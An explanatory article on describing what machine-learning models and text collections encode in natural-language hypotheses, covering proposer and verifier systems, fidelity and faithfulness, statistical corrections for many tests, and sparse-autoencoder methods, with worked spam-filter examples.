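# Putting what a model has learned into words: natural-language rules and hypotheses, and how they are tested

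## What does it mean to put what a model has learned into words?

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. To build a spam filter, a developer collects messages that people have marked as spam or harmless, and a training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that its outputs match those marks as often as possible. Nobody writes down what makes a message spam, but a filter that works on new messages must have learned some regularity that separates spam from harmless messages. The same is true of a model that predicts the next word of a text or a patient's risk of disease.

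That regularity exists only as numbers. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters in its largest version, and nobody can find a rule by reading them. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, has written that people outside the field are often surprised that developers do not understand how their own systems work. One response is to describe the regularities in ordinary sentences, such as "contains a link" for the messages that a filter flags. A sentence that someone uses to decide or predict something about an input is a *verbal rule*. A verbal rule that is either true or false of each input, as "contains a link" is of a message, is also a *predicate*. A verbal rule is a *hypothesis* until someone has tested it.

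Developers want such sentences partly to check a model before they rely on it. A more ambitious use is called microscope AI. People train a model to predict some data, then inspect what it has learned and use that knowledge to make their own decisions instead of deploying the model.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, adds the safety condition that developers should use their inspection tools to confirm that the model only predicts and runs no optimisation of its own. The microscope idea comes from Chris Olah, who then led an OpenAI team that studied the insides of neural networks. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), another researcher's account written after long exchanges with him, illustrates the idea with Google Translate. Google Translate gives answers, whereas a microscope would be an interface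 to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the service. According to the same account, Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with AI systems that act.

Modest versions of this already exist. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, mentions a group that extracted new chess concepts from the game-playing program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, and another that used a network trained on mugshots and judges' decisions to show how defendants' faces affect rulings. According to the survey, the obstacle is that few scientists combine skill in machine learning with enough knowledge of their own field to recognise a new pattern. Putting the patterns into sentences would help, since a radiologist can judge a sentence about scans without knowing anything about the network it came from.

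### Three things to describe

The simplest thing to put into words is a difference between two collections of text. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) built an early system that searches for descriptions of such differences. One of their examples compares public opinion on Twitter last year and this year. "Is optimistic about the pandemic" is a good description if it is true of many of this year's posts and few of last year's. Such a description is only about the data. But if one collection holds every message that a spam filter flagged and the other holds every message it let through, a description that separates them also describes the filter.

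A second target is the response of one part of a model. Between its input and output, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations (Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). A *neuron* is one position in such a list, and it fires when its value is positive. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as examples of neuron descriptions. Many neurons fire for several unrelated kinds of input, which no short sentence describes well, so researchers often describe the features of a *sparse autoencoder* instead. This is a second network that rewrites activations as a weighted combination of a few entries, the features, from a large learned dictionary. People or language models label the features afterwards. *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language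 Models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *text module* for any function that takes text and returns one number, including neurons, features, and fitted models of how a brain region responds to language.

One can also try to state a whole model's decision rule in words. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compares simple rules with a language model's choices between two options, each with several attributes. One rule, to take the option that is better on more attributes, predicted 62 percent of the choices about drugs and 64 percent of those about policy, where chance is about 50 percent. A behavioural model with weights fitted to the same kind of choices predicted 78 and 83 percent. The one-sentence rule therefore captures some of how the language model chooses, but much less than the fitted weights do.

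### A sentence needs an interpreter

A sentence such as "contains a link" needs an *interpreter*, a person or a language model that reads the message and decides whether the sentence is true of it. With a fixed interpreter, the sentence becomes a function that takes a message and returns yes or no, and we can test it like any other function. Zhong and colleagues include the interpreter in their definition. For a sentence *s* and two texts, their function returns 1 if people consider the first text "more *s*" than the second, and 0 otherwise. A majority vote of crowdworkers settles disagreements.

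The same natural-language rule can become a different function under a different interpreter. For example, interpreters may disagree about whether a web address with "dot" spelled out counts as a link. Zhong and colleagues point out that everyone agrees on what the number 7 means, while annotators from different social backgrounds disagree about which sentences are offensive. They conclude that a natural-language hypothesis has no canonical interpretation. Any score therefore depends on both the sentence and its interpreter. A symbolic rule, meaning a formula, a logical expression or a program, avoids this problem because a machine computes it the same way every time.

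Someone who can state a rule correctly may still apply it badly. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people received explanations of an AI's decisions about time series, some more correct than others, and then had to predict further decisions. Among those whose explanations were 85 percent correct, 17 people put the AI's rule into words correctly, but only 8 of them predicted its decisions with an accuracy of 0.8 or better. The gap is large, though the study warns that some of it may be noise from grading short written answers.

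Language models have largely replaced people as interpreters because human judgements are slow and expensive, but the models make their own errors. For example, the model that Zhong and colleagues used to check sentences was less reliable at detecting hyperlinks than a simple rule-based program would have been.

### Proposing and scoring

There are too many English sentences to test them all, and a sentence can't be improved through small numerical adjustments the way parameters are in training. Most methods therefore split the search into two steps. First, a language model called the *proposer* reads a few examples and writes a number of hypotheses. For instance, it might be given some messages that the filter flagged and some that it let through, and asked what distinguishes the flagged ones. Then an interpreter, called the *verifier* in this role, applies each hypothesis to many more examples,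 and the program ranks the hypotheses by the results.

The proposer and the verifier are both necessary. The proposer is given only a handful of texts, so it may describe a quirk of one of them or write something unrelated to any. The verifier can check a much larger sample but cannot write the sentence itself. What the verifier measures depends on the target. For two collections of text, it measures how much more often the sentence is true in one than in the other. For a neuron, it can measure whether the neuron's value rises on text that fits the description; Singh and colleagues have a language model write new text for this test. For a whole model, it measures agreement with the model's outputs.

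### Ten messages and a spam filter

Suppose that a spam filter has processed ten messages and flagged five, and that the hypothesis is "contains a link".

| Message | Contains a link | Filter flags it | Really spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | no |
| 6 | yes | no | yes |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | no | no | no |

The last column is not needed yet. The sentence is true of four messages, and the filter flagged three of them, so the sentence's *precision*, the share of the cases it picks out that are right, is 3/4. The filter flagged five messages in all, so the sentence's *recall*, the share it picks out of the cases it should, is 3/5. *Fidelity* is the share of inputs on which a rule gives the same output as the model it describes. The sentence and the filter agree on messages 1 to 3 and 7 to 10, so the sentence's fidelity is 7/10.

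Agreement on seven messages out of ten is weak evidence. A meaningless sentence with an even chance of agreeing with the filter on each message would match it on seven or more about one time in six. Among sixty such sentences, if they were independent, at least one would almost certainly do so, and a proposer can easily write sixty. Careful researchers therefore keep back some examples, the *held-out data*, while they search, and use them only to test the winner. *Glyph* (2026), a system that extracts concepts from clinical data, uses a stricter version of this test. Of the concepts from radiology reports that it checked, 88.6 percent had a usable verbal interpretation on internal data, and 76.6 and 86.7 percent of the interpretations held up at two outside sites. Radiology reports are a favourable case because they already describe the findings in words.

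The last column of the table gives the true labels. *Accuracy* is the share of inputs on which a rule gives the true label. "Contains a link" is wrong only on message 4, so its accuracy is 9/10. The filter is wrong on messages 5 and 6, so its accuracy is 8/10. The rule is therefore better than the filter at identifying spam, but it is wrong about what the filter does on three of the ten messages. It matches the true labels more closely than it matches the filter.

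No rule can have both perfect accuracy and perfect fidelity unless the model is perfect. Message 6 is spam, but the filter let it through, so a rule that labels it spam gains accuracy and loses fidelity, and a rule that labels it harmless does the opposite. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, takes up an older argument by Zhou that researchers have to choose accuracy if they want to replace the model with something readable, and fidelity if they mean to keep using it. In the second case, a rule that is more accurate than the model is actively bad, because it can hide the model's faults. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reject true labels as a test of explanations for a similar reason, since an explanation has to work for the model's mistakes too. Microscope AI needs both checks, fidelity to establish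 that the sentence came from the model and accuracy to establish that the model was right.

Fidelity only counts how often a description agrees with the model. If the filter actually reacts to the word "free", and messages 1 to 3 happen to contain both that word and a link, the sentence about links still scores 7/10, although links played no part in any decision. A description is *faithful* if it names what the model's output actually depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing a description is to people. They expect no description of a complex model to be perfectly faithful, so they propose measuring faithfulness by degree.

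To test for faithfulness, one has to intervene by changing one property of the input, or a value inside the model, and checking whether the output changes as the description predicts. Zhong and colleagues did this with a spam filter. They had made it by *fine-tuning* RoBERTa-Large, an existing language model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, here a public collection of spam and ordinary text messages. The filter classified 99 percent of messages from that collection correctly. Their search had found that hyperlinks were characteristic of the spam class, so they gave the filter ten of their own research messages that contained links. It flagged all ten as spam. When they deleted the links, it flagged none. The links made the difference for those messages, but ten messages of one kind cannot establish that the filter always depends on links, or depends only on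 them.

The filter also flagged messages 4 and 5 in the table, which contain no link, so it must be responding to something else as well. A description is *complete* if it covers all the behaviour it ought to cover. "Contains a link" is therefore an incomplete description of what this filter flags, even if it is entirely faithful for messages 1 to 3. High fidelity can conceal such a gap. If a filter flags ten of a thousand messages, and a description is true of five of those ten and of no other message, the two agree on 995 messages, a fidelity of 99.5 percent. Yet the description misses half of what the filter flags, so its recall is only 1/2. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) notes that part of the literature uses "completeness" to mean fidelity, so the word could refer to either figure in this example. Some methods are incomplete by design.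 Singh and colleagues state that theirs describes only the inputs that draw the largest response from a module, not the module's full behaviour.

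## How can a program find the sentence that tells two collections of text apart?

In the spam example, the sentence "contains a link" was given and only needed testing. A program that finds such a sentence by itself needs a proposer and a verifier. The 2022 system of Zhong and colleagues is an example of how the two work together. Newer systems have changed much of the procedure, but the 2022 scoring is simple enough to work through by hand.

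### Scoring a sentence on pairs of texts

The goal is to find a sentence that fits collection D₁ better than collection D₀. The program draws a random text x₁ from D₁ and a random text x₀ from D₀. A sentence *s* gets this pair right if people consider x₁ "more *s*" than x₀, and its *classification accuracy* is the share of all such pairs that it gets right. Using pairs lets the search include comparisons such as "is longer", which are neither true nor false of a single text.

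With 60 candidates and 400 pairs for each, a single problem needs 24,000 comparisons, too many to pay people for. The researchers therefore used UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, as the verifier. The program gives it two texts, labelled A and B, and asks (for example) whether it is true that sentence A is more positive. V(*s*, x₁, x₀) is 1 if the model answers yes with x₁ in position A, and 0 if it answers no. The program then swaps the texts and asks again, which gives V(*s*, x₀, x₁). The score for the pair is:

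½ × (V(*s*, x₁, x₀) − V(*s*, x₀, x₁) + 1)

A pair scores 1 if the model answers yes only when the text from D₁ is in position A, and 0 if it answers yes only when the text from D₀ is there. If it gives the same answer both times, the pair is tied and scores ½. Suppose that out of 400 random pairs, the verifier gets 240 right, gets 40 the wrong way round and ties on 120. The sentence's score is then:

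(240 × 1 + 40 × 0 + 120 × ½) / 400 = 300 / 400 = 0.75

The swap protects against a verifier that is biased towards one answer. If a verifier answered yes to everything, every sentence would get a perfect score without the swap, but only ½, the same as chance, with it.

For a yes-or-no predicate, the score depends only on how much more often the sentence is true of one collection than of the other. With a perfect verifier, a sentence that is true of 60 percent of D₁ and 20 percent of D₀ scores ½ × (0.6 − 0.2 + 1) = 0.7, while one that is true of 90 percent of D₁ and 85 percent of D₀ scores 0.525.

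### Proposing sixty candidates

The proposer was GPT-3, which could process only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. The prompt therefore contained just five texts from each collection, followed by an unfinished sentence for GPT-3 to complete: "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Without constraints, GPT-3 typically added a second claim about group 0. The verifier cannot check two statements at once, so the program blocked words such as "group" and cut off each completion at the first comma or full stop.

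Five random texts from each side may not show the difference, because the collections overlap. Many of this year's tweets would fit just as well among last year's. To find better examples, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large to predict which collection each text came from, and ranked the texts by the model's confidence. They drew examples from the top 5 percent, the top 20 percent and the whole collection. For each pool they made ten prompts with different random texts, and GPT-3 completed each prompt twice, which gave 60 hypotheses in total.

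The narrowest pool makes the difference easy to see, but it may lead GPT-3 to describe extreme cases that are rare in the collection. The verifier corrects for this by scoring every candidate on random pairs. The program then returns the five highest-scoring candidates.

Neither the proposer nor the verifier had been trained for its task, and no suitable training data existed. Zhong and colleagues wrote ten hypotheses and used GPT-3 to extend the list to 302, ranging from "is written in first person" to "supports universal healthcare". GPT-3 then wrote texts to fit each hypothesis, and crowdworkers removed those that did not. Zhong and colleagues used these examples to fine-tune the proposer to recover a hypothesis from five texts that fit it and five that do not, and the verifier to recognise which of two texts fits a hypothesis better.

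### Fifty-four tasks with known answers

The researchers tested the system on 54 existing datasets in which every text belongs to one of two classes, such as religious or not religious. People had already written descriptions of one class in each dataset. The system had to describe how that class differed from the other, and the researchers compared its five best sentences with the human descriptions. The versions of the system scored almost the same on an automatic measure of similarity (0.899 to 0.930), so the researchers rated all the sentences themselves, without knowing which version had written each one. "Is about sports team" counted as close to "is about sports", while "there is an earthquake" counted as merely correlated with "people need shelter".

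The table counts the 54 tasks by the best rating that any of the five sentences received.

| Version of the system | Same meaning | Close | Only correlated | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175B proposer, fine-tuned, with verifier | 31 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| 13B proposer, fine-tuned, with verifier | 22 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 13B proposer as it came, with verifier | 11 | 6 | 10 | 27 |
| 13B proposer as it came, no verifier | 4 | 0 | 6 | 44 |

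The first two columns together give the share of tasks on which a system's description matched or nearly matched the human one. For the smaller GPT-3 (13 billion parameters) without fine-tuning, that share was 7 percent. It rose to 31 percent with the verifier, to 61 percent when the proposer was also fine-tuned, and to 76 percent when the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 replaced the smaller one. The best version did much better than it could have by repeating its training sentences, since a proposer limited to those sentences came close on only 10 of the 54 tasks.

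These percentages are generous because they are based on the best of the system's five attempts. If we count only the top-ranked sentence, the best version's score falls from 76 to 59 percent. The verifier also often failed to tell the two classes apart, even when the researchers gave it the human description.

### Faults in well-known datasets

The test treats the human descriptions as correct, and in one case they were misleading. Several research groups have used the SUBJ dataset to test whether a model can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described the "objective" class as "is a plot summary of a film" and the "subjective" class as "is a quote from a film review". The researchers checked the paper that introduced SUBJ and found that the subjective sentences did come from Rotten Tomatoes reviews and the objective ones from IMDb plot summaries. A model can therefore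 do well on SUBJ by recognising film reviews. Descriptions like these earned the lowest rating because they did not match the human ones, and they account for two of the best version's six "unrelated" results.

MNLI is a large dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first or contradicts it. Given only the second sentences, the system reported that those from contradictions more often contain "a negative statement" or "a negative verb". Some models had learned to predict a contradiction whenever the second sentence contained words like "not" or "never", regardless of the first sentence. The system had rediscovered a fault that other researchers published in 2018.

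The system found that the spam messages in the SMS spam dataset have more hyperlinks. On its own, this was only a reason to suspect that a filter trained on the dataset relies on links. The experiment with ten research messages, described earlier, showed that one such filter did.

They also compared the system with a person. An algorithm grouped Wikipedia sentences into clusters, and one of the researchers described ten of the clusters after reading 20 sentences from each. Crowdworkers then judged the descriptions on pairs of sentences. The system's descriptions had an average classification accuracy of 0.80, against 0.77 for the researcher's. But the same researcher had chosen which of the system's five descriptions to use for each cluster, so this was partly a comparison between one person working alone and the same person with the system's help.

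### Searching with a goal

For the spam dataset, the top-rated sentence was 'is a "spam" SMS', which is correct but adds nothing to the label. To get more useful answers, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, added a statement of what the user wants to know. If the goal is to learn how the writing style of high-scoring essays differs from that of low-scoring ones, for example, "achieves higher scores" is true but irrelevant. Given two sets of patients' reports on two drugs and the goal of comparing side effects, their system, D5, might output that patients on drug A more often mention feelings of paranoia.

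D5's proposer reads the goal along with up to 25 texts from each collection. The program selects the texts so that no single word is far more common on one side, because otherwise the proposer tends to report a word instead of an idea. D5 also replaces the comparison of pairs with a test of single texts. It rewrites "is more likely to include slang" as "includes slang", and the score, called *validity*, is then:

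V = (average certainty that the sentence is true of a text from A) − (average certainty that it is true of a text from B)

Certainty is the average of three crowdworkers' ratings, on a scale from 0 ("certainly no") to 1 ("certainly yes"). If a sentence is plainly true of 30 percent of the reports on drug A and 10 percent of those on drug B, and plainly false of the rest, its validity is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. For yes-or-no sentences like this one, the 2022 score can be calculated from validity, and vice versa. Here it would be ½ × (1 + 0.2) = 0.6. During the search, a fine-tuned Flan-T5 language model replaces the crowdworkers.

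Zhong, Zhang and colleagues tested D5 on two sets of problems. The first, SynD5, has 300 artificial problems with known answers. In each, the collections differ completely in something irrelevant to the goal (such as language) and only partly in what the goal is about (such as topic). With GPT-4 as proposer, D5's answer was equivalent to the correct one 27 percent of the time. This fell to 15 percent without the goal, 8 percent without the verifier, and 5 percent without either. Another language model, Claude, judged equivalence, and the figures depend heavily on how strict the judging is. Counting similar answers as correct raises the 27 percent to 53 percent, and using a different judge lowers it to 23 percent.

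The second set, OpenD5, contains 675 real problems without known answers, on texts ranging from airline reviews to rap lyrics. The researchers rated the relevance of the proposed hypotheses without knowing which ones came from prompts that included the goal. They rated 79 percent fully relevant when the prompt included the goal and 52 percent when it didn't. Crowdworkers' ratings improved much less, from 1.44 to 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 2.

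### How many sentences pass by luck?

A significance test is the standard protection against a sentence that does well by luck. It gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the sentence were equally often true of both collections. Researchers commonly accept a result if its p-value is below 5 percent.

Suppose that all 60 of a proposer's sentences are worthless. If each is tested at the 5 percent level, 60 × 0.05 = 3 of them will pass on average. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) makes the same calculation for its tests of changes to prompts. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one sentence passes is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. Proposers often write the same idea several times in different words, which makes the tests less independent. The average is still three, but the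 sentences that pass by luck then tend to be paraphrases of one another.

Ranking makes this worse because it favors candidates that score well by chance. If verifier ties were as common as in the worked example, the best of 60 worthless sentences would score about 0.55 on 400 pairs, and the program would report that sentence as the winner.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 60 sentences, the threshold becomes 0.05/60, or about 0.0008. The chance that any worthless sentence passes is then at most 5 percent, even if the tests are not independent. However, real but modest differences also fail this stricter threshold. *What Were You Thinking?* (2025), a study of why programmers reorganise their code, ran 574 tests, so its corrected threshold was 0.000087.

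The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict because it tolerates some false findings and limits only their expected share among the accepted results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a threshold. With 21 tests and a tolerated share of 10 percent, the threshold is 0.1 × 1/21 for the smallest p-value, 0.1 × 2/21 for the second, and so on. The procedure finds the last p-value that is below its threshold, and accepts that result and every one before it.

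D5 discards any sentence whose p-value is above 0.001, which is close to the Bonferroni threshold for 60 candidates. But it searches in both directions on every problem, so it tests about 81,000 candidates across OpenD5. If none of them described a real difference, about 81 would still pass by chance. D5 reported 3,296 findings, so chance can explain only a small part of them.

Errors by the verifier are a bigger worry, because a significance test assumes the verifier's answers are correct. A verifier that consistently misreads a sentence will produce a tiny p-value if it reads enough texts. To check for this, the researchers kept half of each collection out of the search, picked 21 findings, and had crowdworkers judge them on up to 200 of the held-out texts. They reported that 13 passed the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 10 percent. The weakest of these had a p-value of 0.070, above the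 0.062 threshold that the usual formula gives for the thirteenth finding, so strictly only 12 seem to pass. The researchers had also chosen findings that were likely to pass, so the 21 were not a random sample.

All 13 sentences had lower validity when crowdworkers judged the texts than when Flan-T5 did, averaging 0.12 instead of 0.29. For example, reviews of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary mention a lack of legroom more often than reviews of the main airline. The difference was 0.38 with Flan-T5's labels and 0.16 with the crowdworkers'. Flan-T5 labeled so many texts that chance in sampling can hardly explain a gap this wide. Most of it probably comes from the model and the crowdworkers interpreting the sentences differently.

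Testing on held-out data also removes any advantage a sentence gained by chance during the search, so a single test on the second half has the ordinary 5 percent risk of a false positive. Testing the top five sentences on the second half requires a correction for five tests.

Splitting the data leaves less of it for each test. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) shows the effect on tests of hypotheses about improving predictive models. On a dataset about wine, none of five hypotheses was significant when each was tested on its own held-out portion. On a larger artificial dataset, with about 720 held-out examples per hypothesis, the same procedure found all three real improvements and rejected both false ones.

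### What current systems do differently

Because GPT-3's prompt was short, the 2022 proposer had to guess at a pattern from ten texts. Language models can now read far more, but several recent systems no longer use them to find the pattern. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) first convert every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings and use statistics to select the features that best predict the outcome of interest, such as how many people click on a headline. A language model then puts each selected feature into words, for example "mentions being surprised or shocked". The selection uses the whole collection, so it can find patterns that do not show up in a handful of sampled texts. Movva and colleagues report that their method produced about twice as many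 significant findings as competing methods on real data, with a tenth to a hundredth of the computing power of recent methods based on language models.

Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, compared this kind of feature selection with direct prompting, in which GPT-4.1 is shown sampled texts. They built collections of summaries of US Congress bills that differed in known topics, and scored each sentence 1 if it stated the right difference, 0.5 if it was related and 0 otherwise. When the topics of interest were common, feature selection averaged 0.56 and direct prompting about 0.33. When they were rare, the averages were 0.39 and about 0.06. The gap was less clear on a second measure, which compares the texts each sentence applies to. On that measure, direct prompting did about as well as feature selection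 in the balanced case if the prompt also gave each text's topic.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses an autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on a language model's activations. For each feature, the program calculates the share of documents in each collection in which it is active, and subtracts one share from the other. A language model describes the largest differences in at most ten sentences, and another checks each sentence against every document. This method cost between a half and an eighth as much as having language models propose the differences.

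Searching so many features makes chance findings much more common. If none of 65,536 features really differed between the collections, testing each at the 5 percent level would still yield about 3,300 false findings. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore argues for pairing the generation of many hypotheses with statistical methods designed to test many at once. The sentence also needs its own test, because the statistics support only the feature, which the language model may have described badly.

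Verifiers have changed less than proposers. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), which compares texts written by two models, gives a language model one hypothesis and one held-out text without revealing which model wrote it. The language model scores from 0 to 100 how well the text fits one of the two sources, and the researchers apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the results. They summarise the scores by the AUC (area under the curve), the share of random pairs, with one text from each source, that the scores put in the right order, counting ties as half. The 2022 verifier estimated the same quantity with its swapped questions.

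Other systems run the two steps in a loop. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), one language-model agent proposes a hypothesis and a second tests it statistically. The first agent then uses the result to refine the hypothesis, for instance by narrowing a definition. Each refinement adds another test, so a long loop on the same data brings back the problem of the 60 sentences unless the system accounts for the number of tests or saves fresh data for a final test.

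Corrections and held-out data cannot show why a difference exists. D5 found that women's descriptions of happy moments mention children or family more often than men's. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues warn that this does not necessarily mean family matters more to women, who might mention other people more often in general. Similarly, in speeches by US politicians, mentions of national parks predict the speaker's party only because public land is unevenly spread across the states.

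Xu and colleagues try to remove such distortions by having the researcher name a background variable, such as the topic of a speech. The program groups the texts by this variable and subtracts each group's average from every feature and from the outcome, so that only differences within groups remain. It also gives small groups more weight. On the bill summaries with rare topics, this raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.73, about as high as when the language model received examples of the correct difference. The method fails if a difference points in opposite directions in different groups, because the effects cancel out. For that case, Xu and colleagues let each feature have a separate effect in each group, which raised the score from 0.48 to 0.60.

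The evidence from real data is more limited. Scholars gave an average helpfulness rating of 3.1 out of 5 to the sentences only the adjusted method found and 2.5 to those only the unadjusted method found, but there were just five sentences in each group and two raters for each dataset. The adjustment also covers only the variables a researcher thinks to name.

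## What can be done when one sentence is not enough?

Few regularities fit into a single sentence. In the ten-message example, "contains a link" missed two messages that the filter flagged, and no rewording of a sentence about links would have caught them. The usual remedy is to combine several predicates. For each text, a language model acting as interpreter marks each predicate 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so each predicate becomes a column of 0s and 1s. A regression then finds the column weights that together best predict the outcome.

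Suppose a regression on a filter's decisions gives "contains a link" a weight of 2.5, "mentions a prize" a weight of 3 and "replies to an earlier message" a weight of −3, with a starting value of −2. The regression scores each message by adding the weights of the predicates that are true of it to the starting value. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts the score into the probability that the filter flags the message.

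| Message | Link | Prize | Reply | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize offer with a link | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| Prize offer without a link | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Newsletter with a link | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Friend's reply with a link | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| Plain greeting | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |

A person can read this model line by line, but each weight can be interpreted only together with the other columns. If someone added "includes a web address", its column would be almost identical to the one for links, and the regression could divide the weight of 2.5 between them in nearly any way. The model also assumes that a link adds the same amount to every score. If the filter reacts to links only when a message mentions a prize, the model needs another predicate for that combination.

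Finding the weights is easy, but finding predicates that work well together is harder. Sixty candidates already allow 34,220 sets of three, and a predicate that is weak by itself may cover what the others miss.

### Treating sentences as parameters

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, fit the predicates and the weights together, as parameters of one statistical model. Their basic formula gives each text x in a collection a probability:

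p(x) ∝ exp(w₁φ₁(x) + … + w_Kφ_K(x))

Here φₖ(x) is 1 if predicate k is true of the text and 0 otherwise, wₖ is the predicate's weight, and ∝ means "is proportional to". In one of their examples, "is in English" has a weight of −5 and "is sports-related" has a weight of 3. An English text that is not about sports then scores −5 and a Spanish sports report scores 3, so the sports report is e⁸, or about 3,000, times as probable.

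They build three kinds of model from this formula. The first sorts texts into clusters, each with one predicate. All texts in a cluster are equally probable, so a text in a cluster of 128 has a probability of 1/128. A text that fits no other cluster goes into a background cluster containing the whole collection, where its probability might be 1/2,048. Fitting makes the texts as probable as possible, so it favours narrow predicates that together cover the collection. The second describes change over time. Each weight can change gradually from one text to the next, with a penalty for sudden jumps. A rising weight on a predicate about flu symptoms could warn of an outbreak. The third is a classifier like the spam example, with a separate set of weights for each class.

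Numerical optimisation can't adjust a sentence directly, so the method temporarily replaces each predicate with a direction in the space of embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts' meanings). Instead of a 0 or 1, each text gets a value for how closely its embedding lines up with that direction. Ordinary numerical optimisation can then adjust the directions and the weights.

The program then converts each direction back into words. It sorts a sample of texts by how well they line up with the direction, and GPT-3.5 reads the sorted list and suggests predicates that would explain the order. Flan-T5 applies these predicates to the texts, and the program keeps the five whose columns correlate best with the direction. In each of ten rounds of revision, the program picks the predicate whose removal would do the least harm, calculates the direction that best complements the remaining predicates,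 and looks for a better predicate to match that direction.

To test this, the researchers used data for which they knew the right predicates. They measured success by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). For "contains a link" in the ten-message example, precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/5, so F1 is 2/3. The table shows averages over five collections for clustering and four for change over time. For classification, it shows the result on one collection.

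| Method | Clusters | Change over time | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model proposes predicates directly | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Full method without revision | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Full method without the numerical stand-in | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Full method | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

A method built only for clustering scored 0.62 on the first task, so the general method does no worse there. Its errors are often reasonable sentences at the wrong level of detail. For example, on a collection of encyclopedia entries, the best match for both "animal" and "plant" was "a specific species of plant or animal", which covered twice as many texts as either class.

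Zhong, Wang and colleagues also applied the classifier to votes in which people chose between answers from Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus, two language models with similar overall ratings. Voters favoured Llama on open-ended questions and Claude on technical questions and queries containing code. The maintainers of the voting site had reached much the same conclusion by hand.

### Naming the features last

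The main drawback of this method is the amount of computation it needs, since a language model must check every candidate against every text. HypotheSAEs, by Movva and colleagues, avoids most of this work by using the language model only at the end.

The method first trains a sparse autoencoder, without using the outcome, to represent each text's embedding of 1,536 numbers with a few of roughly a thousand features. A regression then predicts the outcome from the features, with a penalty on large weights that pushes most of them to exactly zero. The program adjusts the penalty until the desired number of features, such as 20, remains. For each remaining feature, GPT-4o compares ten texts on which the feature is strong with ten on which it is weak and writes a sentence that distinguishes them. It does this three times. A cheaper model applies each sentence to 200 texts, and the program keeps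 the sentence with the highest F1.

Movva and colleagues justify this order with an inequality. Let the separation S of a feature be the difference in the average outcome between texts where it is active and texts where it is not, and define S for a sentence in the same way. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1, then:

S(sentence) ≥ S(feature) − δ, where δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the smaller of the shares of texts where the feature is off and where the sentence is false)

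Precision and recall measure how well the sentence picks out the texts that activate the feature. Most features are active on few texts, so the denominator is close to 1. A predictive feature with an accurate name therefore gives a predictive sentence. In practice, however, the guarantee is weak. Suppose a feature has a separation of 0.16, its name has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8, and the denominator is 0.95. Then δ is 0.21, and the inequality guarantees nothing. On news headlines, 14 of the 15 significant sentences had separations of 0.16 or less. The method therefore has to be judged by its results. Whether a feature's name describes it accurately is a separate problem.

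On artificial tasks with known answers, Movva and colleagues report an average gain in F1 of at least 0.06 over every competing method. The closest competitor was BERTopic, an older method that clusters embeddings. The gain over BERTopic was 0.10 and 0.07 on two tasks with Wikipedia articles but only 0.02 on bills from the US Congress, where BERTopic's sentences were closer in meaning to the right answers than theirs.

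The differences were larger on real data. Each method wrote 20 sentences for each of three questions: which headlines attract clicks, which restaurant reviews come with high ratings, and which party a speaker in Congress belongs to. Each method's 20 sentences for a question then went into one regression on held-out data, and a sentence counted as significant if its weight was reliably different from zero after correction for multiple tests. This rule penalises paraphrases, because a sentence adds little to the prediction when another in the set means nearly the same thing. The table also includes HypoGeniC, in which a language model revises a list of hypotheses. The times and costs are for the congressional speeches.

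| Method | Significant, out of 60 | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs (Movva and colleagues) | 45 | 18 minutes | $1.29 |
| Sentences as parameters (Zhong, Wang and colleagues) | 24 | 905 minutes | $69.92 |
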